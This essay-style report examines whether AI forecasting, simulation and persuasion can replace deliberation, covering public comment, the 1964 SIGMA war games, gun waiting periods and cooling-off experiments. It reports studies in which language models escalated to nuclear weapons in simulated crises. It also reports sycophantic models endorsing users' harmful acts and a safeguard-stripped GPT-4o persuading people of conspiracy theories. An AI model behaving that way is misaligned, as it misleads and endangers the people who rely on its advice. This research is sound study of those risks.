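People often accept a decision they dislike more readily if they had a fair chance to argue against it. Even a fully accurate prediction can't give them that chance. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that for people to consent to power, they must "be and feel seen". They welcome AI tools that summarise what people have said and help them find common ground. They say the results can guide a group, as a compass does, but warn against letting the tools make binding decisions.

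They also argue that the process of deciding shapes what people want. An ordinary poll records the opinions people already have, but they may change their minds after discussing the issue. In October 2013, a small brewer probably had no opinion about contamination plans for animal feed. He may have formed one over the following months, after hearing from his trade association and talking to the farmer who collected his grain. A model would have to predict the opinion he would hold after those conversations. If it succeeded, the FDA would know what he would have thought, but he might never have heard of the rule.

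Few people need to feel heard about the font on a safety label. Feeling heard matters much more when a government asks people to bear a serious loss for the benefit of others, because they then have to live with the decision and with the people who made it.

### People who never write in

Some people go unheard in comment periods too. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that organisations with the money for technical work dominate them. Fan and Yao cite earlier research in which business commenters influenced the content of final rules and other commenters did not. The brewers had national associations, lawyers and sympathetic members of Congress, but a few hundred people whose payments have stopped by mistake may have none of these.

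*The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) argues that we should compare simulated consultation with the realistic alternative, which may be no consultation or one that commercial or political interests can hijack. If an agency wasn't going to ask the public anything, a simulation that finds a third of the likely objections is an improvement. But the paper concedes that simulations become less reliable for narrower groups, and those are often the groups that nobody else represents.

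Spangher and colleagues partly test whether AI can represent a group. Instructing a model to write as a member of a group changed which side it took much more than which points it made. When a model wrote as a labour union, its claims were hardly more likely to match those of real unions than those of anyone else. About three-quarters of the unions' claims concerned safety, compared with 6% of the models'. The models also agreed with unions less than with most other groups, though other human commenters apparently did too.

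Even this test covers only people who commented. Nobody can tell how well the model represents the views of people who never write in without finding some of them and asking, because they left no comments to compare with the model's. They also have no way to correct it. The agency decides which of them to simulate, and it could rerun the simulation if it disliked the result.

AI could instead help these people speak for themselves. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* proposes that agencies publish plain explanations of their proposals, written by AI from the official record. In a more ambitious version, the AI would discuss the proposal with people and connect their worries to the relevant parts of it. A claimant could describe her situation in her own words and end up with a comment that the agency has to consider. But the same technology makes it easier to flood an agency with fake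 comments. The models in Spangher and colleagues' study were much better at imitating how people argue and write than at predicting what they would say.

### Draft rules in twenty minutes

Some American officials already plan to use AI to make rules faster. Drawing on agency records and interviews with six employees, ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation intended to write regulations with Google's Gemini. The department's top lawyer, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes, according to Engadget's *Trump admin reportedly plans to use AI to write federal regulations*. Officials apparently think AI can do 80% to 90% of the work of writing a rule (Ascher, 2026, *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*).

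"We don't need the perfect rule," Zerzan said. "We want good enough" (quoted in Coburn, *Government by AI?*, 2026). *USDOT Plans on Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Write Regulations* (Auto Connected Car, 2026) reports that Gemini produced a draft proposal within minutes at a demonstration in December 2025, but that its drafts often lacked text the law requires. The US Department of Transportation had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

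Writing a complex regulation can take months, so faster drafting could save a lot of time, mainly before the public sees the proposal. The department must still publish the proposal, take comments and consider them. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) proposed a new rule on its own rulemaking procedures on 16 May 2025 and published it 346 days later, on 27 April 2026. A 20-minute first draft would not have shortened that period.

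AI can also shorten some of that second period. At least seven federal agencies report using it to help analyse comments. This is reasonable when thousands of people have made the same few points, and the comments still come from real people with a right to an answer. The models' own comments tended to be procedural arguments, and Spangher and colleagues worry that a summary might reduce real comments to the same. An official who read such a summary of the brewers' letters might learn only that several commenters wanted a definition clarified.

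Faster drafting also leaves less time for someone like the clerk to notice a mistake by chance. If the draft takes 20 minutes, the comment period may be the first time anyone thinks about breweries. The agency can make up for some of this by having AI look for unexpected effects before publishing a proposal. But if it uses the saved time to publish three times as many proposals, brewers and farmers will have three times as many to read.

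## War games before an escalation: Vietnam in 1964 and language models today

An organisation can have its own people look for faults in a plan before it acts. It can appoint a red team to argue against the plan, or hold a war game in which some of the players take the enemy's side. In September 1964, senior American officials at the Pentagon played out a war with North Vietnam that included heavy bombing. The game went badly for the American side, but the United States began the real bombing campaign about five months later.

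AI forecasting, simulation and red-teaming can replace time to reflect only if they find the faults in a plan and the decision-maker changes the plan as a result. In 1964 the critics of escalation in Vietnam were largely right, but the plan went ahead anyway.

### SIGMA II-64

With North Vietnam's help, communist insurgents called the Viet Cong were gaining ground in South Vietnam, a weak American ally. Walt Rostow, a planner at the State Department, thought a credible threat to bomb the North's factories would make its leaders rein in the insurgents. Harold Ford's *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam* describes how this idea gained support, as seen from inside the CIA.

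In 1964 the Pentagon held two war games to test the bombing of North Vietnam. Working-level officers played the first, SIGMA I-64, in April. Ford, who was there, recalls that by the end the North had been heavily bombed but was still pressing its war in the South. The American side could expand the war and risk bringing in China, or back down and lose prestige. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, came to comment on the last day and angrily claimed that someone had rigged the game.

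Much more senior people played SIGMA II-64 in September. The American team, Blue, included LeMay, the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy and the CIA director John McCone. On the opposing team, Red, the Defense Department official Harry Rowen played Ho Chi Minh, the North's leader. Each side had a policy team that set strategy and an action team that worked out the moves, while umpires known as Control decided what was allowed. The game was set in April 1965.

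Blue sent troops and aircraft to the region and destroyed every North Vietnamese target on the game's original list. It then mined the harbour at Haiphong and bombed the North's only machine-tool factory. Red mostly avoided a direct fight. It kept sending soldiers south, shelled American airfields, publicised the horrors of the bombing and tried to undermine the South's government. By the end, Blue was planning landings in North Vietnam and air strikes on China, and its members disagreed about whether to use nuclear weapons. Losing its factories had not forced the North to stop, because its economy was mostly farming and it largely fed itself.

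The real bombing began in February and March 1965 and increased gradually, an approach the game had given officials reason to doubt. Ground troops followed. The Hoover Institution, which holds records of six SIGMA games, credits the games with foreseeing that the war might need 500,000 American troops and with correctly dating the bombing and the Marines' landing. The dates are less impressive than they sound, because the players of SIGMA II did not come up with the Marine deployment themselves. The staff who prepared the game had included an order sending Marines in late February 1965 in its opening scenario.

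Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs Hoover's war-gaming programme, warns against judging a game by whether it predicted the future. The consistency of results across the series of Vietnam games is more persuasive. *The Wargames That Prophesized America’s Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) reports that bombing repeatedly led to a long, costly war in the games, even when the scenario, rules and players changed.

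### Why the game changed so little

McCone and George Ball, the under-secretary of state, both recorded that playing the games had reduced their confidence in bombing. Ball asked his boss why they were considering an air campaign that a recent war game had shown to be ineffective. But LeMay, Bundy and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, dismissed the games as useless and biased. One complaint was that they gave airpower too little weight. Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results went beyond McNamara to President Lyndon Johnson.

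In 1964 a committee led by Robert H. Johnson, a State Department official, also doubted that bombing would make North Vietnam give in. In the Los Angeles Times' *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (1985), Johnson says he has been assured that people at the highest levels read the committee's study, but that they "felt that they had no alternative". His committee had no alternative to offer that would have prevented a communist victory. Ford counts twelve intelligence estimates on Vietnam in the year from June 1964, eight of them about likely reactions to American moves.

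Ford thinks senior officials cared less about Vietnam itself than about America's position in the world. The historian Mark Moyar argued at a Hoover event in 2024 that the president expected the war to be awful but thought losing South Vietnam would be worse, because other Asian countries would then fall to communism like dominoes.

Some invented numbers show how this belief could make a good warning irrelevant. Suppose an adviser counts the loss of South Vietnam as 100 points of harm. A failed bombing campaign costs 120, because the South falls anyway and the fighting does further damage, and a successful campaign costs nothing. If p is the chance of success, bombing looks better than giving up when

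120 × (1 − p) < 100,

which is true for any p above about 17%. A war game that cut the adviser's estimate from 60% to 20% would change his opinion of the campaign a great deal and his decision not at all. But if he counted the loss of South Vietnam as only 40 points, and a failed campaign as 60, he would need a 33% chance of success. The same war game would then change his decision.

The domino theory, which held that the loss of South Vietnam would bring down its neighbors, mattered at least as much as the belief about bombing. In June 1964 the president asked the intelligence agencies whether the theory was right. They answered that no other country in the region was likely to fall quickly, with the possible exception of Cambodia. By then the government had already made the theory official policy, and the agencies' estimate seems to have had no more influence than the war games.

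Even an official who believed the warning could still support the war. McCone thought that if the United States bombed, it should do so suddenly and on a large scale. In April 1965 he wrote that ground troops would probably have limited effect and that the army would keep needing more, but he supported the decision to send them. A game that shows one version of a plan failing may persuade people to try a more forceful version.

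Ford also blames the poor relationship between McCone and President Johnson, who had inherited him from John F. Kennedy. But Ford doubts that a closer relationship would have made more than a modest difference, given all the other pressures towards war.

This episode is evidence against the claim that good analysis is enough, but it is not evidence that waiting would have worked better. Ten months passed between the first game in April and the start of sustained bombing. Officials had time to hear objections, and several put theirs in writing. According to Ford, the idea of bombing gained momentum over those months. Faster analysis would have lost little here, because the delay did not correct the mistake either.

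### How language models play a war game

Each SIGMA game took almost 1,000 hours of work to design and run. If language models play all the roles, planners can repeat a game many times with far less effort.

Researchers had begun testing this by 2024. Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries in conflict with each other. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results: most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and easily changed their choices when the scenario changed.

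*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each turn went like this:

1. Each model writes an assessment of the situation, its own abilities and its opponent's credibility.
2. It forecasts the opponent's next move and states how confident it is.
3. It chooses a public signal and a private action from a list that runs from complete surrender to full nuclear war. The two can differ, so a model can bluff.
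4. The program applies both sides' actions at once. Occasionally it replaces an action with a more aggressive one, to represent an accident or a misunderstood order. Only the side that had the accident is told that it was one.
5. The result goes into each model's record of the game. Recent turns count most, but a serious betrayal stays prominent.

The models played 21 games totaling 329 turns and wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning. That is about three times the length of the recorded discussions among Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban missile crisis.

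The table gives the share of its games in which each model reached each level.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | Full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice, both times because the accident rule escalated a choice that was already extreme. Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war once. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games.

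The list included eight concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them. When a model was losing, the most it did was fight less hard. Threats did not work well. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost every time. When the scenario set a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won 75% of them. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne can't be sure that the time limit itself caused the change. If it did, describing a situation as urgent could make a model's advice more aggressive, which is a problem for anyone who uses a model to make up for a lack of time.

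### Do the games predict people?

A war game helps predict an adversary only if the player on the other side behaves as the adversary would. These models used nuclear weapons in nearly every game, though no country has used one in war since 1945. They also never made a move like the Soviet Union's withdrawal of its missiles, which ended the Cuban missile crisis. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev. He also points out that eighty years is a short record and people might have used these weapons if a crisis had gone a little differently.

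The results depend heavily on which models play. In one scenario about an alliance, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of strategic nuclear strikes within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. A planner who ran only one of these games would get a result that reflected the models more than the alliance.

A model can also give a different answer when asked the same question again. Jensen and colleagues gave eight models 151 nuclear-policy scenarios in many versions, each as a single multiple-choice question, and asked each question five times. On questions about escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases. Between 8% and 23% of each model's answers recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Seven of the eight models recommended these most often when advising North Korea. The test can't show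 whether this reflects sound strategy or a stereotype.

No model recommended actual nuclear use in more than about 2% of its answers, far below the rate in Payne's games. Part of the difference is that players in a game make many decisions. If two players made 16 decisions each, with a 2% chance of nuclear use at each decision, at least one of them would use a nuclear weapon in about 48% of games. The rest of the difference presumably comes from the different models and scenarios, and from the players' reactions to each other.

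Payne thinks simulations of this kind could be powerful tools, but only after researchers have calibrated them against human behaviour. Until then, they are probably better for finding possibilities than for estimating their likelihood. If a model playing North Vietnam moves more soldiers south when the bombs fall, an official doesn't have to believe that Hanoi thinks like the model to check whether the roads could carry those soldiers.

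Like language models, the people who played Hanoi in 1964 were only imitating it. But RAND, a research organisation that advises the American military, interviewed nearly 150 captured Viet Cong fighters and some defectors, and concluded that they were highly motivated. The author Mai Elliott said at the Hoover event that John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defence who had played on the American side in September, couldn't believe the findings. More realistic information about the enemy might therefore not have persuaded him.

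### A red team at Central Command

*Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?* (Gerber, 2026) describes a more recent correct warning that had no effect. Alexandra Gerber served in 2012 and 2013 on the red team at US Central Command, the headquarters responsible for American military operations in the Middle East. The team's job was to find weak assumptions in the command's own plans before the plans were settled.

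In 2013 those plans assumed that Afghan forces could keep the Taliban from power after the international mission ended, and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon collapse. The red team challenged both assumptions. Events supported its doubts, since the Taliban took Kabul in 2021 and Assad held on until December 2024. (These are two cases that a former member chose to describe, so they don't show how often the team was right.)

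The planners accepted that the red team might be right. But they had no clear way to prepare a formal alternative plan without an order, and they weren't required to show the alternatives to whoever was making the decision. They were also short of time, and a second set of possibilities would have complicated their work.

Gerber distinguishes between war games, which test a plan against an enemy's moves, and red teams, which question the plan's underlying assumptions. A plan can do well in a war game even if it wrongly assumes that an ally's army will fight. The distinction also applies to Vietnam, because SIGMA II was a much more direct test of whether bombing would work than of whether losing South Vietnam would endanger the rest of Asia.

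Her main remedy is to require commanders to hear the red team's findings and planners to write down why they reject them. American intelligence agencies have had a similar rule since 2015. Her remedy would probably have helped in 2013, when planners agreed with the criticism but had no procedure for dealing with it. It would have done less in 1964, because critics already sat on the working groups that planned the bombing, and LeMay could easily have written down why he disagreed with them.

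Gerber would also use forecasts to decide when to reconsider a plan, for instance if the expected strength of a partner's army starts to fall. AI forecasters could track hundreds of such assumptions at once with little effort. This is a good use of them, but it works only while the plan is unfolding slowly enough to be changed.

### More objections or better decisions

A simpler way to criticise a plan is for each member of a team to imagine that a year has passed and the plan has been a disaster, and then write down why. Supporters of this exercise often cite a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, which found that people gave more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain. A longer list of reasons can be useful, but it does not necessarily lead to a better decision.

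A language model can produce such a list in seconds. It can also play devil's advocate in a meeting, arguing against whichever option the group prefers. It has no career to risk by contradicting a general, but a model that tends to agree with its user would be poor at the job. A group can also ignore a program more easily than a colleague who will be at the next meeting.

To see why the number of objections is a poor measure, suppose a plan has one serious flaw that would cost £100 million. Let f be the chance that the critics find it, and c the chance that the decision-maker then fixes the plan. The average saving is

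f × c × £100 million.

If f is 50% and c is 10%, criticism saves £5 million on average. An AI system that raised f to 90% would increase this to £9 million, while keeping the original critics and raising c to 50% would increase it to £25 million. AI criticism mostly improves f, and it could lower c if the flaw appears 34th on a list of 60. These figures don't subtract the cost of dropping good plans because of bad objections.

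A proper test of an AI devil's advocate would therefore set groups problems with known best answers, give only some groups the AI, and compare their final choices. Counting the objections they discussed would measure only part of f.

Payne's games contain small examples of good criticism that had no effect. In one turn, Claude's written assessment included a warning that it might be giving too little weight to the risks of further escalation, but Claude still escalated that turn by threatening strategic nuclear strikes. In another game, Gemini's output included the point that its opponent's repeated false alarms might hide a real attack, but it then forecast that the opponent would hold back, and the opponent attacked that turn.

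### Learning by playing

Some people think the main benefit of a war game or a forecast goes to whoever does the work. The economist Tim Harford compares AI forecasting to having a language model write an essay. However good the essay is, the person who pressed the button has missed out on thinking it through. He cites research by Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments made people less politically polarised. Their finding supports the idea that forecasters learn something, though it concerns their attitudes rather than the quality of their decisions.

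If this is right, premise 3 of the substitution claim is doubtful, because a report can give the decision-maker the same conclusions in less time but not the judgement that comes from working them out. The opposing view is that a clear report is enough for most purposes, just as a driver can trust a bridge without checking the engineer's calculations.

The SIGMA games offer some support to both views. McCone and Ball took the lessons seriously, but LeMay and Bundy took part in the same series and rejected them. Ball may also have been easy to persuade, because he had helped to study the limited effects of Allied bombing on Germany in the Second World War. Robert Johnson's written report strengthened his doubts about Vietnam, so a report could convince someone who was already receptive. A better test would randomly assign officials to play a game or read about it, then compare their decisions.

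Playing did teach some people about their own side. After the April game, two CIA officers were disturbed by how many colleagues had assumed that bombing would make the North call off the insurgents. They wrote to McCone that the players had also seriously underestimated the influence of American public opinion. If language models had played every role, the game would have exposed the models' assumptions instead of the officials', which would have stayed hidden until the real war.

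An official could instead play the American side while models play everyone else. The official would still learn much of what a full game teaches, and the game would take much less work to stage. The most senior officials, who can seldom spend days on a game, might also spare an hour for this version. But they might become good at beating the model and mistake this for understanding the enemy.

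## Waiting periods and the calmer second judgement

Critics give a decision-maker reasons to reconsider, but people's judgement can also change overnight without any new reasons. Suppose the minister wrote the order to stop payments on the morning a newspaper ran a front-page story about benefit fraud. By Thursday the story might have faded, and the minister might reread the order and find it excessive, although nobody had pointed out a flaw or reported a new fact.

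To replace this effect of waiting, an AI system would have to bring people to the calmer judgement within minutes, or predict what that judgement would be. Nobody seems to have tested either on ministers. There is plenty of research, though, on the effects of laws that make people wait, much of it about guns.

### Handgun waiting periods

Some American states make handgun buyers wait, usually two to seven days, before they can take the gun home. The wait doesn't change who may own a gun, and it gives the buyer no advice. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) studied every change in these laws between 1970 and 2014.

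They compared states that changed their laws with states that didn't. In an invented example, gun homicides fall from 100 a year to 80 in a state that adopts a waiting period, while in similar states without one they fall from 100 to 95. The first state would presumably have had about 95 as well, so the law gets the credit for a fall of about 16%. The full calculation does this for all states and years at once:

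ln(death rate) = state + year + β × waiting period + γ × background check + other factors.

The state term accounts for permanent differences in violence between states, and the year term accounts for national trends. β is the effect of the waiting period. A β of −0.19, for example, means a fall of about 17%, because e^−0.19 is about 0.83.

Luca and colleagues found that waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17% and gun suicides by 7% to 11%. Homicides without a gun did not change significantly, so people don't seem to have switched to other weapons.

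States choose when to pass such laws and may be changing in other ways at the time, so the Brady Act, a federal law, provided a better test. From February 1994 to November 1998, it forced 19 states to introduce a five-day wait. Gun homicides fell by 17% and gun suicides by 6%. The Act also required background checks, but some states had checks without a wait, which helped the researchers separate the effects of the two.

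### Later estimates

Researchers have since agreed more about suicides than about homicides. A team led by Griffin Edwards found that purchase delays prevented suicides but not homicides (Medical Xpress, 2018). *Impulse purchases, gun ownership, and homicides* examined a six-month surge in demand for guns in 2012 and 2013 and found a small effect on homicides. In *Age and Suicide Impulsivity*, Donohue, Cai and Ravi (2023) used county records to compare age groups.

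Three more studies have appeared since 2025. ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* summarises one by Arnold and Priestley. Psychiatric News' *Requiring Handgun Permits, Waiting Periods, and Licenses for Concealed Carry May Prevent Firearm Suicides* describes another by Maple Goh and colleagues. The third, *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.* by Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026), covers the longest period, going back to 1959.

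| Study | Change in gun suicides | Change in homicides |
|---|---|---|
| Luca and colleagues, 2017 | −7% to −11% | −17% (with guns) |
| Edwards's team, 2018 | −2% to −7% | None |
| *Impulse purchases, gun ownership, and homicides* | – | −2% |
| Donohue and colleagues, 2023 | −3.3% | – |
| Arnold and Priestley, 2025 | −5% | – |
| Goh and colleagues, 2026 | −13% | – |
| Hadah and colleagues, 2026 | −12% | – |

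The smaller suicide figures are probably closer to the truth. Goh's team could not draw causal conclusions from its data. Donohue and colleagues show that the method common in earlier studies can give wrong estimates when it compares states that adopt a waiting period with states that already have one. On their own data, the older method gave a fall of 7.0% and the corrected method gave 3.3%.

The 12% estimate depends heavily on the method. In an August 2025 version of the same paper, Hadah and Compta used a different method and found a fall of about 7%, which was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Luca and colleagues' suicide estimate was also not robust to letting each state follow its own long-run trend, though their homicide estimate was.

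RAND (2026) has reviewed gun policy research for a decade, and the last scheduled edition of its review covers 207 studies. According to We Are The Mighty, the review links measures that limit access to guns during a crisis, including waiting periods, to fewer suicides and some reduction in homicides. A wait of a few days probably prevents some suicides and may prevent some homicides.

### How much of this is cooling

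A waiting period may save lives for reasons other than giving people time to calm down. Luca and colleagues mention that the buyer may miss the opportunity to use the gun, or that someone who wants one for a bad but temporary purpose may not bother to buy it. *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* adds that a wait gives the police time to spot people buying guns for someone who is not allowed to own one.

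*Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* points out that suicide attempts with a gun are far more often fatal than attempts by other methods. A delay could therefore also save lives among people whose crisis has not passed, if they turn to another method instead. But if many people had done this, deaths by other methods should have risen, and Donohue and colleagues found no such increase.

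The study's main evidence that people cooled off is that the fall was largest among adults aged 21 to 34, at 6.1%, and not statistically clear among older people. This fits with young adults tending to be more impulsive. But the study defines an impulsive suicide as one that a delay in getting the chosen means could prevent. By that definition, any life saved by a waiting period counts as evidence of impulsiveness, whatever the person was feeling.

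Hadah and colleagues report the opposite pattern, with the largest falls among people over 55, though that estimate was also too uncertain to rule out no effect. They found that suicides without a gun rose by 12.6% after states repealed their waiting periods, while gun suicides rose by only 4.5%. It is not obvious why repealing a rule about guns would increase suicides by other means. They acknowledge that other policies or social changes in the same states may explain part of what they found.

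The length of wait needed is another clue to how waiting periods help. Donohue and colleagues cite research in which periods of intense suicidal thinking lasted only a few hours on average. If waiting helps because people outlast these periods, the first day or two should provide most of the benefit. Hadah and colleagues estimate that each extra day of waiting reduces gun suicides by another 0.74%. They treat this estimate as only suggestive, but if it is right, a process slower than a few hours of cooling off also contributes.

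Geographic differences are better evidence that the wait itself matters. Arnold and Priestley found the largest effect in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a waiting period. Buyers closer to such a state can presumably drive there to avoid the delay. An AI adviser would be even easier to avoid, because the user can just close the window. A waiting period works without persuasion, even on people who don't want to calm down.

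### Unfair offers, answered now or later

Laboratory experiments can come closer to isolating the effect of cooling off, because the researcher controls what changes during the delay. Many use the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone offered $1 out of $10 would gain a dollar by accepting, yet many people refuse, apparently because the offer makes them angry.

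In *Let Me Sleep on It* (2011), Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel had some players answer at once and others after about ten minutes. Those who answered at once accepted fewer than 20% of low offers, while those who waited accepted 65% to 75%, although the offers did not change during the delay.

Jörg Oechssler, Andreas Roider and Patrick Schmitz tried a much longer delay in *Cooling Off in Negotiations* (2015), a large internet experiment. After 24 hours, players dividing lottery tickets for big prizes rejected fewer unfair offers, but players dividing cash rejected about as many as before. A day therefore had less effect on the cash players than ten minutes had in the earlier experiment. The experiments also differed in other ways, so they can't show how long people take to cool off, but they do show that a longer delay doesn't always calm people more.

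These results offer some support for the middle version of the substitution claim, in which analysis shortens the wait. If ten minutes can be enough, a department may not need to wait a week just for the minister to calm down. The experiments also show why a calm decision isn't always better. A player who still refuses $1 the next day may believe that people should punish unfairness even when it costs them money. Some anger is also justified. Claimants who stayed furious about their stopped payments long enough to organise might get them restored.

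### Ten minutes with an AI

A conversation with an AI takes about as long as the delay in Grimm and Mengel's experiment. The best-known evidence that such a conversation can have lasting effects comes from a study of conspiracy theories. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked about 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it (*Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, 2024). GPT-4 Turbo then argued against each person's reasons over three exchanges. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still that much lower two months later.

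Waiting alone would probably not have achieved this, since many participants had presumably believed their theory for years. If the minister is angry because of a false figure in the newspaper, a good AI adviser could correct the error before lunch. With only a wait until Thursday, the minister might be calm but still believe the figure.

But the conversations worked mainly by supplying facts. In follow-up experiments, Costello and his colleagues found that the effect largely disappeared when the model had to persuade people without evidence. A minister may have all the facts right and still be too angry to weigh them sensibly, and more facts would not obviously help.

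The same persuasive ability can make people's judgement worse. In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues removed the safeguards from GPT-4o and told it to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory. Arguing for the theory raised people's belief in it about as much as arguing against the theory lowered it. So if someone changes their mind after talking to an AI, that is weak evidence that they have reflected well.

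An ordinary AI assistant may not try to change an angry user's mind. Myra Cheng and colleagues tested eleven models for *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (*Science*, 2026). The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or harming someone.

In the experiments that followed, participants talked to an AI about interpersonal conflicts, including real ones from their own lives. Those who talked to an agreeable AI were surer that they had been right and less willing to make amends than those who talked to a less agreeable one. They also rated the AI more highly and were more willing to use it again. A furious minister who asked such a system about the fraud order might get better arguments for it without reconsidering it.

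Developers can design against this. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) reviews techniques that make people think before they use an AI's advice, such as having them commit to their own answer first. These techniques make people less likely to accept bad advice. In one 2019 experiment that de Jong cites, just slowing an algorithm down helped users judge its accuracy.

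Nearly all the evidence comes from single sessions, so the benefit may not last. De Jong expects people who see the same prompt every day to start clicking through it, as they do with security warnings. People who already enjoy thinking hard seem to gain the most, though they may need the help least. An organisation that bought AI to save time also has a reason to prefer a rival product without the pauses.

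### Comparing a conversation with a wait

No published study seems to have directly compared talking to an AI with a waiting period. In the conspiracy experiments, the control group also talked to the AI, but about something else. Cheng and colleagues compared one kind of AI with another. Neither design can show whether a good conversation would help an angry person as much as a night's sleep.

A trial that could show this might go as follows.

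1. Recruit people who have just written an angry message to a colleague, landlord or relative and want to send it.
2. Assign them at random to decide at once, to decide after ten minutes of an unrelated task, to decide after ten minutes with an AI that questions them, or to decide the next day.
3. Hold every message for a week, then ask everyone to decide again.
4. Draw lots to determine whether the first or the second decision takes effect, so that people have a reason to take both seriously.
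5. Compare how often the first decision in each group agrees with the one a week later.

The unrelated task controls for the time a conversation takes. If it worked as well as talking to the AI, the result could not be credited to the AI. Holding the messages makes the trial a little artificial, but otherwise people might defend a message simply because they had already sent it.

The trial would also have to be large. If about half of the decisions agreed in each group, researchers would need more than 1,200 people per group to show that the conversation was at most five percentage points worse than a day's wait. As with the AI forecasters, finding no significant difference in a small trial would not show that the conversation and the wait were equally good.

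Even a clear success would apply only to people who agreed to have the conversation. The trial should therefore count how many people in the AI group refuse it or give up after a minute, which gun buyers can't do with a waiting period.

### Software that slows people down

Designers of interactive technology have tried to encourage reflection for decades, with limited success. In *Reflective Computing*, Akhtar (2026) reviewed 134 systems published between 1996 and 2026, ranging from habit trackers to tools for working with AI. Two people scored each system on seven qualities that support reflection, such as whether users control the pace and whether the system leaves them some unfilled time.

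Only 20 of the 134 systems met Akhtar's definition of reflective computing, and none scored strongly on all seven qualities. Of the 134, 51 controlled the pace themselves. Only 12 helped people go beyond describing what had happened, for example by questioning it. Persuasive technology and human-AI interaction systems scored lowest. These results give little support to the idea that AI could provide the benefits of a pause.

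Akhtar chose the systems as notable examples rather than sampling them at random, so these figures don't describe all such technology. Most of the systems also had some other purpose, and it would be unfair to call a navigation aid a failure because it doesn't prompt reflection. The review measures the systems' design, so it can't show whether people who used the higher-scoring ones made better decisions.

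Systems that let people set the pace scored much higher overall, though some of that advantage may be built in, because control over the pace is one of the seven qualities. Akhtar concludes from this result that slowness has value only when people choose it, a principle that matters for the minister. Waiting periods for guns are hard to reconcile with that principle, because they seem to save lives, and the people they save did not choose to wait, at least not at the time.

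### Calculating the calm decision

A more ambitious proposal removes both the wait and the conversation. An AI system would calculate what someone would decide after calming down and thinking carefully, and that decision would take effect at once.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, described a version of this for the whole of humanity in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He starts with a man who asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knew this would give him box B, because the man would ask for it if he knew the facts.

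Yudkowsky then proposes correcting for more than missing facts. He thinks a powerful AI should act on what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", which he calls their extrapolated volition. In the full term, "coherent extrapolated volition", "coherent" means that the AI acts where different people's extrapolated wishes agree and mostly holds back where they conflict.

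He also describes three problems that can arise for a single person. The calculation may have too much "spread" to show which of several conclusions the person would reach. The person's wishes may contradict each other, which he calls "muddle". Or the conclusion may be at such a "distance" from the person's present views that they could hardly understand it even with an explanation.

Others have proposed that humanity should instead carry out the reflection for real. In this "long reflection", people safe from immediate catastrophe would take as long as they needed to work out their values. One objection is that nobody would need to live through it. Whoever supervised the period would have to keep out bad influences on people's thinking, such as manipulation, while letting in good ones, such as sound arguments. A system that could tell these apart would already understand a great deal about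 how people's values should develop, so it could take shortcuts to the answer, with less suffering and waste.

Suppose someone complains during the long reflection that people who hate posting on social media have too little influence. If the system makes no corrections, the loudest people may decide the future, but if it corrects for every such complaint, it steers the discussion so closely that the participants do little more than carry out what it has calculated.

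This objection too readily assumes that a system able to judge a process would also know its result. A good judge can tell which evidence a jury should hear without knowing what verdict the jury will reach. Some shortcuts would no doubt be possible. In the minister's case, a system might predict at once that any calm person would correct an arithmetical error in the order, but it is much harder to calculate whether that person would also find the order cruel.

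### Why the calculated decision is not the same

An AI system's prediction of what someone would decide after reflection can depend on how it simulates that reflection. A minister who meets the fraud investigators before visiting the clerk in a local office may reach a different view from one who visits the clerk first. Sometimes the order alone settles the outcome. For example, three siblings deciding whether to sell, rent out or keep an inherited house may make a different choice depending on which two options they vote on first.

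| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Sell | Rent | Keep |
| Ben | Rent | Keep | Sell |
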